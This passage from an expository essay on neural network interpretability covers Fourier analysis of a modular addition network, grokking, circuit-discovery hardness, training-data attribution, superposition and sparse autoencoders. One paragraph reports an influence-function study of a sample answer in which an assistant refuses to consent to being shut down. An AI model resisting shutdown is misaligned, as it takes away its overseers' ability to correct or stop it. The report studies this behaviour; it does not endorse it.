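The last step is necessary because a single dial gives some answers almost the same score. On this dial, 15 is at mark 97, right beside 7, and scores 0.998. The network uses five step sizes, or frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm using the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency used, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

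They also intervened in the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden units' activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability. These interventions are stronger evidence than the wave patterns alone, which might have been a by-product of some other method.

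*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP computes but not how its ReLUs compute it, although the rule in step 2 requires multiplication and a ReLU does not multiply. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an answer for a simpler network that adds modulo 23, with 512 hidden units and no attention. The weights into and out of each unit trace two waves of the same frequency, and the phase of the outgoing wave, meaning its shift along the axis, is twice that of the incoming one. A single unit gives a noisy signal, but the units that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel when the network adds up their outputs. He, Wang and colleagues prove this for units that square their input and observe the same pattern in networks with ReLUs.

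*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar algorithm in a network that reads its inputs one after another. But different training settings can lead to different circuits for the same task, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

### The delayed jump in accuracy

The addition network soon got every training sum right but failed on most of the test sums for thousands of epochs. At around epoch 10,000, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a training run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%.

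Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could track how it developed using two measurements. They computed the loss using only the five key frequencies, to see how well the rotation method worked by itself. They also computed the loss on the training sums without those frequencies, to see how much the network relied on memorised answers.

Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training sums. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but its performance on the training sums depended increasingly on the key frequencies. The test loss fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, and the network did not grok without it or some similar pressure towards small weights. The network had therefore learned the rotation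 method before its test accuracy improved.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extends this to networks that never generalised because many of their training labels were wrong. The experimenters read the phases of the waves from the weights and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8% accuracy where the trained networks had scored 0.40%. In both experiments, the weights contained most of a good method while the test scores were still poor, so a tester who looked only at outputs would have missed it.

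### Whether the addition network refutes the conjecture

The addition network has about one 35,000th as many weights as the smaller Apertus model, but nobody could understand it just by looking at it, and decoding it took Nanda and colleagues a great deal of manual work. It therefore looks like a small, inference-opaque model. But 227,000 weights are still far too many to survey. Reading them at one per second would take 63 hours, and reading the 23,552 weights in the modulo-23 network of He and colleagues would take six and a half. Neither network refutes the conjecture, partly because nobody has specified how few weights a network must have to count as small.

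The addition network is stronger evidence against the claim that size alone makes a network opaque. It has as many weights as it did before anyone studied it, but an expert who knows to apply a Fourier transform can now explain, in general, why it gives the answers it does. The transform replaces each list of 113 numbers with another list of the same length, but the new lists are readable because nearly all of their entries are close to zero and the rest match something mathematicians already understood.

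Søgaard could say that the transform showed how small the network was. In the network of He and colleagues, for instance, four numbers (a frequency, a phase and two heights) nearly reproduce all 46 weights of a hidden unit. It would be just as accurate to say that the transform gave meaning to variables that had none. Size and instrumentality are therefore hard to separate here, which is a problem for a test that adds them one at a time.

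### Short accounts and faithful accounts

Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a long novel, where any short summary leaves out a lot and a shorter one leaves out more. He proposes choosing the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of its length and its disagreement with the network. Deleting weights does not shrink a large network enough to make it interpretable. Some methods can remove 95% of the weights with only a small drop in performance, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000.

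A description of a network can perform the network's task well without matching the network exactly. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the addition network's output scores with their sum of five cosines, the test loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. The sum performs better because it omits the network's own small errors, which also makes it a slightly inaccurate description of the network.

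Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the trade-off between how much accuracy a proof can guarantee and how many cases it must check. They trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned a simple method. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network copies the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues used this account to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of all inputs right. An account that fits the parameters better can guarantee higher accuracy, and a more complete account leaves fewer cases to check.

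| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its three paths and check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify two of the paths further | 2 million | 61.0% |

The first proof is entirely faithful to the network but explains nothing about it. The second is about four million times shorter, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. As the proofs get shorter still, the guaranteed accuracy drops quickly. Even in these tiny networks, the weights do not follow the simple account exactly, and Gross and colleagues could find no structure in the deviations. A proof therefore has to assume that the deviations combine in the most damaging way, so the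 short proofs guarantee much less accuracy than the networks actually have.

### How hard it is to find the smallest explanation

A short, faithful account of a network may exist and still be very hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits in networks made of ordinary dense layers. One problem they studied is to find a limited number of units that produce the same output as the whole network when all the others are off. For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of it in a time bounded by a fixed power of the case's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that they believe is harder still.

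The difficulty remains in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation. It is easier to find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one unit needed to do so. Such a circuit, which they call quasi-minimal, is easy to find but may include many unnecessary units. They suspect that popular search methods, which delete one component at a time, often find circuits of this kind.

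*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of how deleting one component at a time can mislead. The inputs x and y are each 0 or 1. A search has reduced the circuit to three components, one equal to y and two equal to x, and the circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of its components are 1. The two copies of x cancel, so the output is always y. Removing any one component makes the output wrong for some inputs, so all three look necessary. But both copies of x can be removed together, because the remaining component still outputs y.

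If the standard conjecture in computer science is right, the hardness results rule out any efficient method for finding the smallest circuit in every network. The search may still be easy in a particular network, because a proof of worst-case hardness needs only some difficult cases, and trained networks may not be among them. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that real networks avoid the difficult cases, given the mixed record of current search methods. Nanda and colleagues did find a convenient structure in the addition network, but they found it by noticing periodic patterns, without searching for a smallest circuit. People can also understand a mechanism from a circuit that has a few unnecessary units.

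Practical results are better than the worst case might suggest. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in small vision networks and used a verification program to prove that each circuit's output stayed close to the full network's under all small changes to the images. When the search checked circuits only on sample images, it took under a second, and 10% to 47% of the circuits passed verification, depending on the dataset. When the search included verification, all of them passed. On images of handwritten digits, the verified circuits averaged 16 hidden units, compared with 13 for those checked only on samples, and each verified search took about ten minutes. Current verification programs cannot handle the largest models.

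## Why knowing the training process does not reveal what was learned

The developers of a network choose its data, loss and update rule, but they would need to know more than these to work out what it learned by following its training from the start instead of decoding the finished weights. A very small learning system is enough to demonstrate this.

The perceptron, which dates from the 1950s, has one weight for each input number and no hidden units. Its score for an input is the weighted sum of the numbers, and it classes the input as positive if the score is above zero. Training takes one example at a time. If a positive example scores zero or below, training adds the example's numbers to the weights. Otherwise the weights stay the same.

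Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and there are two positive examples, (1, 1) and (1, 0). If (1, 1) comes first, it scores 0, so the weights become (1, 1). If (1, 0) comes first, it also scores 0, so the weights become (1, 0). In both cases, the other example then scores 1 and changes nothing.

Both perceptrons classify both training examples correctly, so further epochs would not change their weights. But the first gives the new point (−1, 2) a score of −1 + 2 = 1 and classifies it as positive, while the second gives it a score of −1 and classifies it as negative. Adding both examples in a single batch produces a third perceptron, with weights (2, 1), which puts the new point on the boundary.

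The order of the examples matters because an example changes the weights only if the current weights give the wrong output for it, and the current weights depend on the earlier examples. Order also matters in deep networks, since each gradient is calculated at the current weights. Deep networks also start from random weights, so two runs on the same data in the same order can still end with different weights.

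### Søgaard's argument about order

Søgaard concludes that incremental training is enough to make a model training-opaque, however small it is. He illustrates this with a network that has only two weights. Thousands or millions of training examples may have affected each weight, and usually nobody has recorded their order.

He makes an exception for algorithms that are guaranteed to converge on the same result. ID5R, for example, updates a decision tree one example at a time, but it builds the same tree from the same data regardless of order. Related algorithms, such as ID4, do not guarantee this. A similar exception applies when the loss has a single lowest point and training continues until it gets there. Deep network training is not guaranteed to converge on the same result.

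None of this makes a model inference-opaque, as the randomly drawn network showed. A training-opaque model can be easy to read. For example, a perceptron with weights (1, 0) classifies an input as positive exactly when the first number is above zero. Anyone can see this from the weights, even if nobody remembers which training example came first.

### Asking what one example contributed

Training-data attribution tries to connect a model's behaviour to particular training examples, usually by estimating how the model would behave if it had been trained without a given example.

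For the perceptron, we can find out whether a training example mattered by removing it and retraining. In the run that began with (1, 1), removing that example leaves only (1, 0), so the weights become (1, 0) and the perceptron now classifies (−1, 2) as negative. But in the run that began with (1, 0), removing (1, 1) changes nothing.

Retraining a large model once for every example is out of the question. The text part of the Apertus finetuning mixture alone would require 3.7 million runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer from the finished model instead. Barez and colleagues derive the formula by letting one training example z count slightly more in the average loss. This tilts the loss a little, and its lowest point moves. The influence of z on a quantity M, such as the loss on a test question, is

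influence = −∇M · H<sup>−1</sup> · ∇L(z)

All three terms are evaluated at the trained weights. ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the training example, describes the tilt. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, one for each pair of weights, and describes the curvature of that loss. Multiplying the tilt by the inverse of H gives the movement of the weights. ∇M, the gradient of M, converts that movement into a change in M.

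A model with one weight, w, illustrates the formula. It always predicts w, its loss is half the squared error, and its training data are 1, 2 and 6. The best w is their average, 3. For the example 6, the slope of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3. The curvature is 1, and if M is the prediction itself, the slope of M is also 1. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3. Removing the example cuts its weighting in the average loss from 1/3 to 0, so the formula predicts that w will fall by 1/3 × 3 = 1, to 2. The true answer is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The formula is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weighting, but with a thousand examples its estimate of the change would be off by only 0.1%.

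Deep networks pose a more serious problem because their training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and in some directions the loss may be flat or curve downwards, so that H has no usable inverse. Researchers commonly replace H with a related matrix and add a positive constant to its diagonal. Barez and colleagues explain that the formula then estimates something different, namely how the weights would shift if the example counted slightly more while the weights and outputs had to stay close to their present values. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, therefore interprets influence as a response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than a direct prediction of retraining without it. Programs also have to approximate H because of its size. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries.

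Other methods use more of the training process. Datamodels retrain a model many times on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts an output based on which examples were included. TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. At each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of the gradients on the training example and the test example, then multiplies the result by the learning rate.

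The two-weight network from the first section illustrates one step of TracIn. At the starting weights, the gradients for its two examples were (−2, −4) and (−0.5, −1). Their dot product is 5, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the first example should lower the loss on the second by 0.5. That loss actually falls by 0.41, from 0.5 to 0.09. Such errors can accumulate over thousands of steps.

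### How well the estimates match retraining

The most direct test of an attribution method is to remove some data, retrain the model and compare the result with the method's prediction. Researchers usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the effects of different removals correctly and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, simplified the problem by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, which removed chance differences between runs. They could then ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data. Their method works backwards through the whole training run to compute exactly how a small change in each example's importance would have affected the final output. When they removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.96,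 compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. But the predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, and explaining one output took three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested another method that follows the training run but needs less computation. They removed one example from one update and let training continue. Results depended heavily on the learning rate. In a small image network, lowering the rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised the correlation from 0.09 to 0.79, because smaller steps make a straight-line approximation more accurate.

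Neither experiment involved training a language model from scratch. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to models trained on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The test problems required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never occurred in the arithmetic training data. Over a run of 30,518 steps, the values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even the lower rate compounds to a factor of about 10<sup>53</sup>, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth produced scores that the computer could represent, but they barely predicted the effects of removing data. The same method worked well over short stretches of training.

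| Experiment | Data removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom, image classifier | random 1% | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, finetuning of a language model with 2 billion weights | random 1% | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues, four networks with up to about 1 billion weights | one example from one update | 0.09 to 0.84 |
| Lee and colleagues, full run, 86 million weights | random blocks of text | 0.17 and 0.22 |
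| Lee and colleagues, 100-step stretches, 152 million weights | random blocks of text | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Lee and colleagues also compared the scores of the same blocks of text across different runs. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rankings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. As with the perceptron, but on a larger scale, a block that mattered in one run need not matter in another.

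The broad kinds of data were more consistent, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. When Lee and colleagues deleted the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Part of this effect may come from format, because the test problems were laid out like the worked examples.

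### Whether influential examples are relevant

A method could predict the effects of retraining and still be hard to learn from, if the examples it picked out had no visible connection to the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used filters to find training sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or the two names involved in a fact. They trained one model with the sentences these filters found and one without. They then chose test items that only the first model got right, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each item had the property.

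The rate was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search found relevant examples every time. For facts, the best rate was 35%. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris without France.

Not all of these are mistakes. A sentence about Paris alone may well make "Paris" a more likely answer. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only three or four percentage points, so the model apparently draws on a good deal of indirect evidence. This makes its answers harder to trace to a source, even with a perfect attribution method.

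### Attribution in the largest models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. One example was an answer in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal is reluctant to part from its crew, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

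This suggests that the larger model connected texts by theme, but the evidence is indirect. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. They checked their estimates against the modified question about small shifts near the current weights, not against the results of retraining. They also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a training passage were in reverse order.

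By 2026, attribution methods had been applied to a model with 70 billion weights, the larger Apertus model. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients of 3.8 million of its finetuning examples, so that they could answer many questions without recalculating the gradients. They did not search its pretraining data. Retraining a model this large would have taken too much compute, so they instead took one extra training step on the examples ranked most influential. This raised the probability of the answer by about 0.4 percentage points on average. In a much smaller model, where they could remove individual examples and retrain with 50 random seeds, the correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.40.

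### What saved checkpoints reveal

Attribution is used to find the training examples behind a behaviour, while checkpoints show when the behaviour and its mechanism appeared. The best-known mechanism studied through checkpoints is the induction head, an attention component that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A B C and later A B again, an induction head raises the predicted probability that C comes next. It relies on an attention head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each position. At the second B, the induction head uses this information to attend to C, the token that followed the first B, and copies it.

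Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues that tracked induction heads during training. To measure how much a model benefited from earlier text, Olsson and colleagues subtracted its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. Early in training, models predicted mainly from token frequencies, and having already seen a pattern didn't help them when it recurred. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, induction heads formed and the measure improved sharply, but the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

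The finished weights contain the induction heads but no trace of this timing. A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when none of its components does. According to Barez and colleagues, experiments in controlled settings found that many heads developed gradually and that their combined effect produced the sharp improvement. They also caution that almost all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers identify a mechanism in the finished model and then look for it in earlier checkpoints, as with the grokking network that learned addition. Few have predicted a change before it happened.

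### Changing the training to test a cause

Induction heads and better use of context appeared together, but this does not establish that one caused the other, because a third change could have produced both. Switching the heads off in the finished model would show whether the model now depends on them, but not what caused the improvement during training.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture, building the earlier head's contribution into the attention calculation so that the mechanism needed only one layer. One-layer models then learned to use context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models improved at it sooner. This is much stronger evidence that the mechanism causes the ability than the fact that the two appear at the same time.

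Researchers can also change the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces internal components to training examples, then alters those examples to see whether the components still form. In Deep Ignorance, a project that Barez and colleagues discuss, researchers removed documents related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge.

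Such experiments are easiest to interpret when the removed data have little effect on how the model learns from the rest, but this is not always the case. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made the model memorise more of other people's. Nobody could have learned either result from a record of the original training run.

### Whether a complete log would be enough

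One objection to Søgaard is that training-opacity results from poor record-keeping. Developers could save the starting weights, every batch in order and every update, and then nothing about the training would be hidden.

The objection succeeds for the two perceptrons. Anyone who knows the order can recompute the weights in a few seconds and explain why the perceptrons disagree. Søgaard himself says that a network's training is inaccessible only when its history is missing. A log is useful in practice for large models too. Deng and colleagues note that replaying it removes any mismatch in the batches and the learning-rate schedule. Ilyas and Engstrom's accurate predictions depend on reproducing a run exactly.

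But a log of a large model's training, like a printout of its calculations, would be too long to understand. Recording every weight change in the 948-step preference stage of the smaller Apertus model would take about 7.6 trillion entries. No expert could read such a list and say how the data produced the weights, so the model would still be training-opaque. Experts would need a summary, and Søgaard suggests trying to predict a model from a few dozen characteristics of its dataset. The results of Lee and colleagues offer some support for studying data at this broader level, since whole families of data had consistent effects across runs but single blocks did not.

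Researchers also cannot tell from a training log what the weights compute. Even for the small addition network, Nanda and colleagues had to decode the final weights before they could trace the rotation method through the checkpoints.

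## Why single units rarely have a single meaning

People trying to interpret a trained network often start with its hidden units. They run thousands of inputs through the network, pick out the ones that activate a unit most strongly and look for something they share. This works for some units in image classifiers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of early-layer units that respond to curves. But *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a unit that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. In large language models, units with one clear meaning seem to be rare.

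### Concepts spread over units

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Polysemanticity is easy to confuse with distributed representation, where one concept is spread over several units, and with superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

A layer with two units can have distributed features and polysemantic units without superposition. Suppose the feature "dog" raises both units by 0.71, while "invoice" raises the first by 0.71 and lowers the second by the same amount. Both features are distributed, and both units are polysemantic. But the layer has as many dimensions as features, and the two features' directions are at right angles. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives about 1 for a dog and 0 for an invoice, so neither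 feature affects the measurement of the other. A third feature would not fit at right angles to both, so storing it would require superposition.

The architecture affects whether features line up with units. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to put a feature on its own unit. The residual stream of a transformer has no such operation. Rotating all its vectors and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate would leave the model's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything.

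A feature is harder to define. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe features as interpretable properties encoded in neurons. Elhage and colleagues are reluctant to make interpretability part of the definition, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might use a chemical structure nobody yet understands. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

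### Features as directions

Most of this research assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which features correspond to directions in activation space. The dot product of an activation vector with a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding that direction to the activations makes the network behave as if the feature were more strongly present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some.

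The best-known evidence that networks store features as directions comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Researchers have also changed the behaviour of language models by adding a single direction to their activations. There is also a theoretical argument, based on the fact that a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. This lets a unit in the next layer pick out a direction in one step, whereas extracting a feature stored in a more complicated way would take further layers.

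Barez and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the weak version and counts against the strong one. One of their counterexamples is the network that adds by rotation, which stores a number as a position on each of several dials. No direction has a dot product with the network's activations that rises steadily as the number goes from 0 to 112. A defender could reply that the real features are the sines and cosines, each of which does have a direction. That reply works, but it makes the strong version very hard to refute, because whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, as Elhage and colleagues note.

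A direction that controls a model's behaviour may not be the only structure that represents it. For example, researchers can push a language model towards or away from refusing requests by changing its activations along one direction, but Barez and colleagues point out that other structures in the same model may also represent refusal.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features and two units. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The layer stores the sum of the active features' arrows. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of this sum with each arrow and applies a ReLU. Each arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

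| Active features | Dot products | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the unwanted −0.5s and the answer is exactly right. When two are active, each cancels half of the other, so both come back at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel completely and the layer looks the same as when none are. Researchers call these errors interference. Both units are polysemantic, since the first reacts to all three features and the second to two.

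Representing the third feature is worth the interference only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each one is active with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error with the three arrows is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give the first two features a dimension each and always output the third feature's average value, p, which gives an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal when p is one third. If each feature is active half the time, sharing the space raises the error from 0.25 to 0.56. If each is active 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error about 65-fold, because two features almost never occur at once.

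Many features of real data are this rare or rarer. Elhage and colleagues note, for example, that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Large layers also have room for many more features than the two-dimensional case suggests. A space of 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.03. If a hundred other features are active at full strength, their interference typically adds up to about 0.3, so the network still needs most features to be inactive most of the time.

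### Toy networks that choose their own arrows

I chose the three arrows above by hand.

 Elhage and colleagues tested whether gradient descent would find such arrangements by itself. Their networks compress a list of n features into m dimensions and then rebuild the list:

output = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b)

Here x is the list of features, each column of W is the arrow for one feature, and b is a list of adjustable biases. Multiplying by W adds up the arrows, and multiplying by its transpose W<sup>T</sup> takes the dot products. In the artificial data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

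When a network has two dimensions for five features, how many it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

The network needs the ReLU to store more features than it has dimensions. In the three-arrow example, removing the ReLU would leave the two −0.5s in the output even when only one feature was active, so there would be an error every time. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network without the ReLU to squeeze 20 features into five dimensions, it kept only the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The network with the ReLU also kept only those five when all features were active, but it stored more and more features as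 they became sparser. The less important features shared space first. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

The biases remove interference that the ReLU alone cannot. In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, so arrows of length 1 have a positive dot product of 0.31. If the arrows have length 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, a feature at full strength still gives an output of about 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 0. The bias also makes faint features fainter, so a feature with a strength of 0.5 gives an output of only about 0.28.

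The best arrangement of features can change abruptly. With two features and one dimension, the network can drop either one of the features or store both in opposite directions, which works as long as they are not active together. As Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the features, the best solution jumped between these options. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never did tended to get opposite ones.

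In larger toy networks, the arrows formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is specific to their set-up, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The experiments do show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that this happens when features are sparse.

### Looking for the directions

If a language model stores its features in superposition, researchers have to find the directions that represent them without a list of features to start from. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

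Each dictionary item has two parts. Its encoder weights determine how active the item is for a given activation vector, using a weighted sum and a ReLU. Its decoder direction is what the item adds to the reconstruction. For an activation vector x, the loss is

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ f<sub>i</sub> |d<sub>i</sub>|

where x̂ is the reconstruction, f<sub>i</sub> is the activity of item i, and |d<sub>i</sub>| is the length of its decoder direction. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most items stay at zero, and λ sets the balance. Without the factor |d<sub>i</sub>|, training could evade the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions very long.

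The penalty also makes activities too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose x has length 1 and points exactly along one item of length 1. The item's activity should be 1, but with λ = 0.2 the loss is lowest when it is 0.9. One popular variant avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active items, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

A dictionary item starts as an unnamed direction. To label it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model proposes a description. They can then check whether the description fits other texts that activate the item, and whether turning the item up or down changes the network's output as expected from the label. The second check matters because an item could track a topic perfectly without the network using it.

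### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

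One item responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Other items responded to brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, and some to more abstract things, such as sarcasm or errors in code. To check labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well an item's description matched the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They picked the first four items named here because their meanings were straightforward, so these do not show what a typical item is like.

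Many items were dead, meaning that they did not respond once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Items in the dictionary | Dead | Items left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of features that didn't work. They regarded their collection of features as incomplete and said they had no rigorous way to tell whether it captured the model's computations faithfully.

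### How dictionaries go wrong

Dead items waste computing time but do not mislead anyone. The three arrows help to explain some worse failures. The first two arrows add up to a new arrow of length 1 that points halfway between them. A dictionary of the original arrows needs two items at full strength to describe this new arrow, with a penalty of 2λ. An extra item for the combination can describe it alone, with a penalty of λ. If the two features occur together often enough, training will favour the extra item, even though the network that produced the activations has no separate feature for the pair.

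Something similar happens in absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of an item that responds to words starting with S. It may not respond to "short", because a separate item for "short" has absorbed part of its direction, and the training penalty is lower for one active item than for two. A researcher who reads the label "starts with S" will probably assume that the item responds to all such words.

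When researchers train a larger dictionary, one item may split into several. An item for "bank" may become one for investment banks and another for river banks, which is an improvement, or it may break up into items that respond only to particular words. The number of features researchers find therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary they chose.

The random seed also affects which features a dictionary contains. According to Barez and colleagues, two dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds often share fewer than half their features. Frequent, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a great deal. This is awkward for the theory of superposition, which holds that superposition is most useful for rare features. Mathematicians have shown that a dictionary can be recovered uniquely if its directions are close enough to perpendicular, but the directions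 in a language model probably are not. Finding features without labels therefore requires assumptions that we cannot confirm from the activations alone.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary also leaves part of the activations unexplained. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, this was up to 35% of the variance, and even a small part of the variance could matter a lot for some outputs. When researchers already know which concept they want to find, a simple probe trained on labelled examples has detected it better than a sparse autoencoder. The dictionaries are more useful for exploration, when researchers don't know what to look for.

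### Following a prompt through a language model

A list of active features does not show how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in 2025 to trace these connections, and Barez and colleagues describe the method in detail. Its basic tool is the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then substitute these features for the MLPs to get a replacement model whose parts are easier to label.

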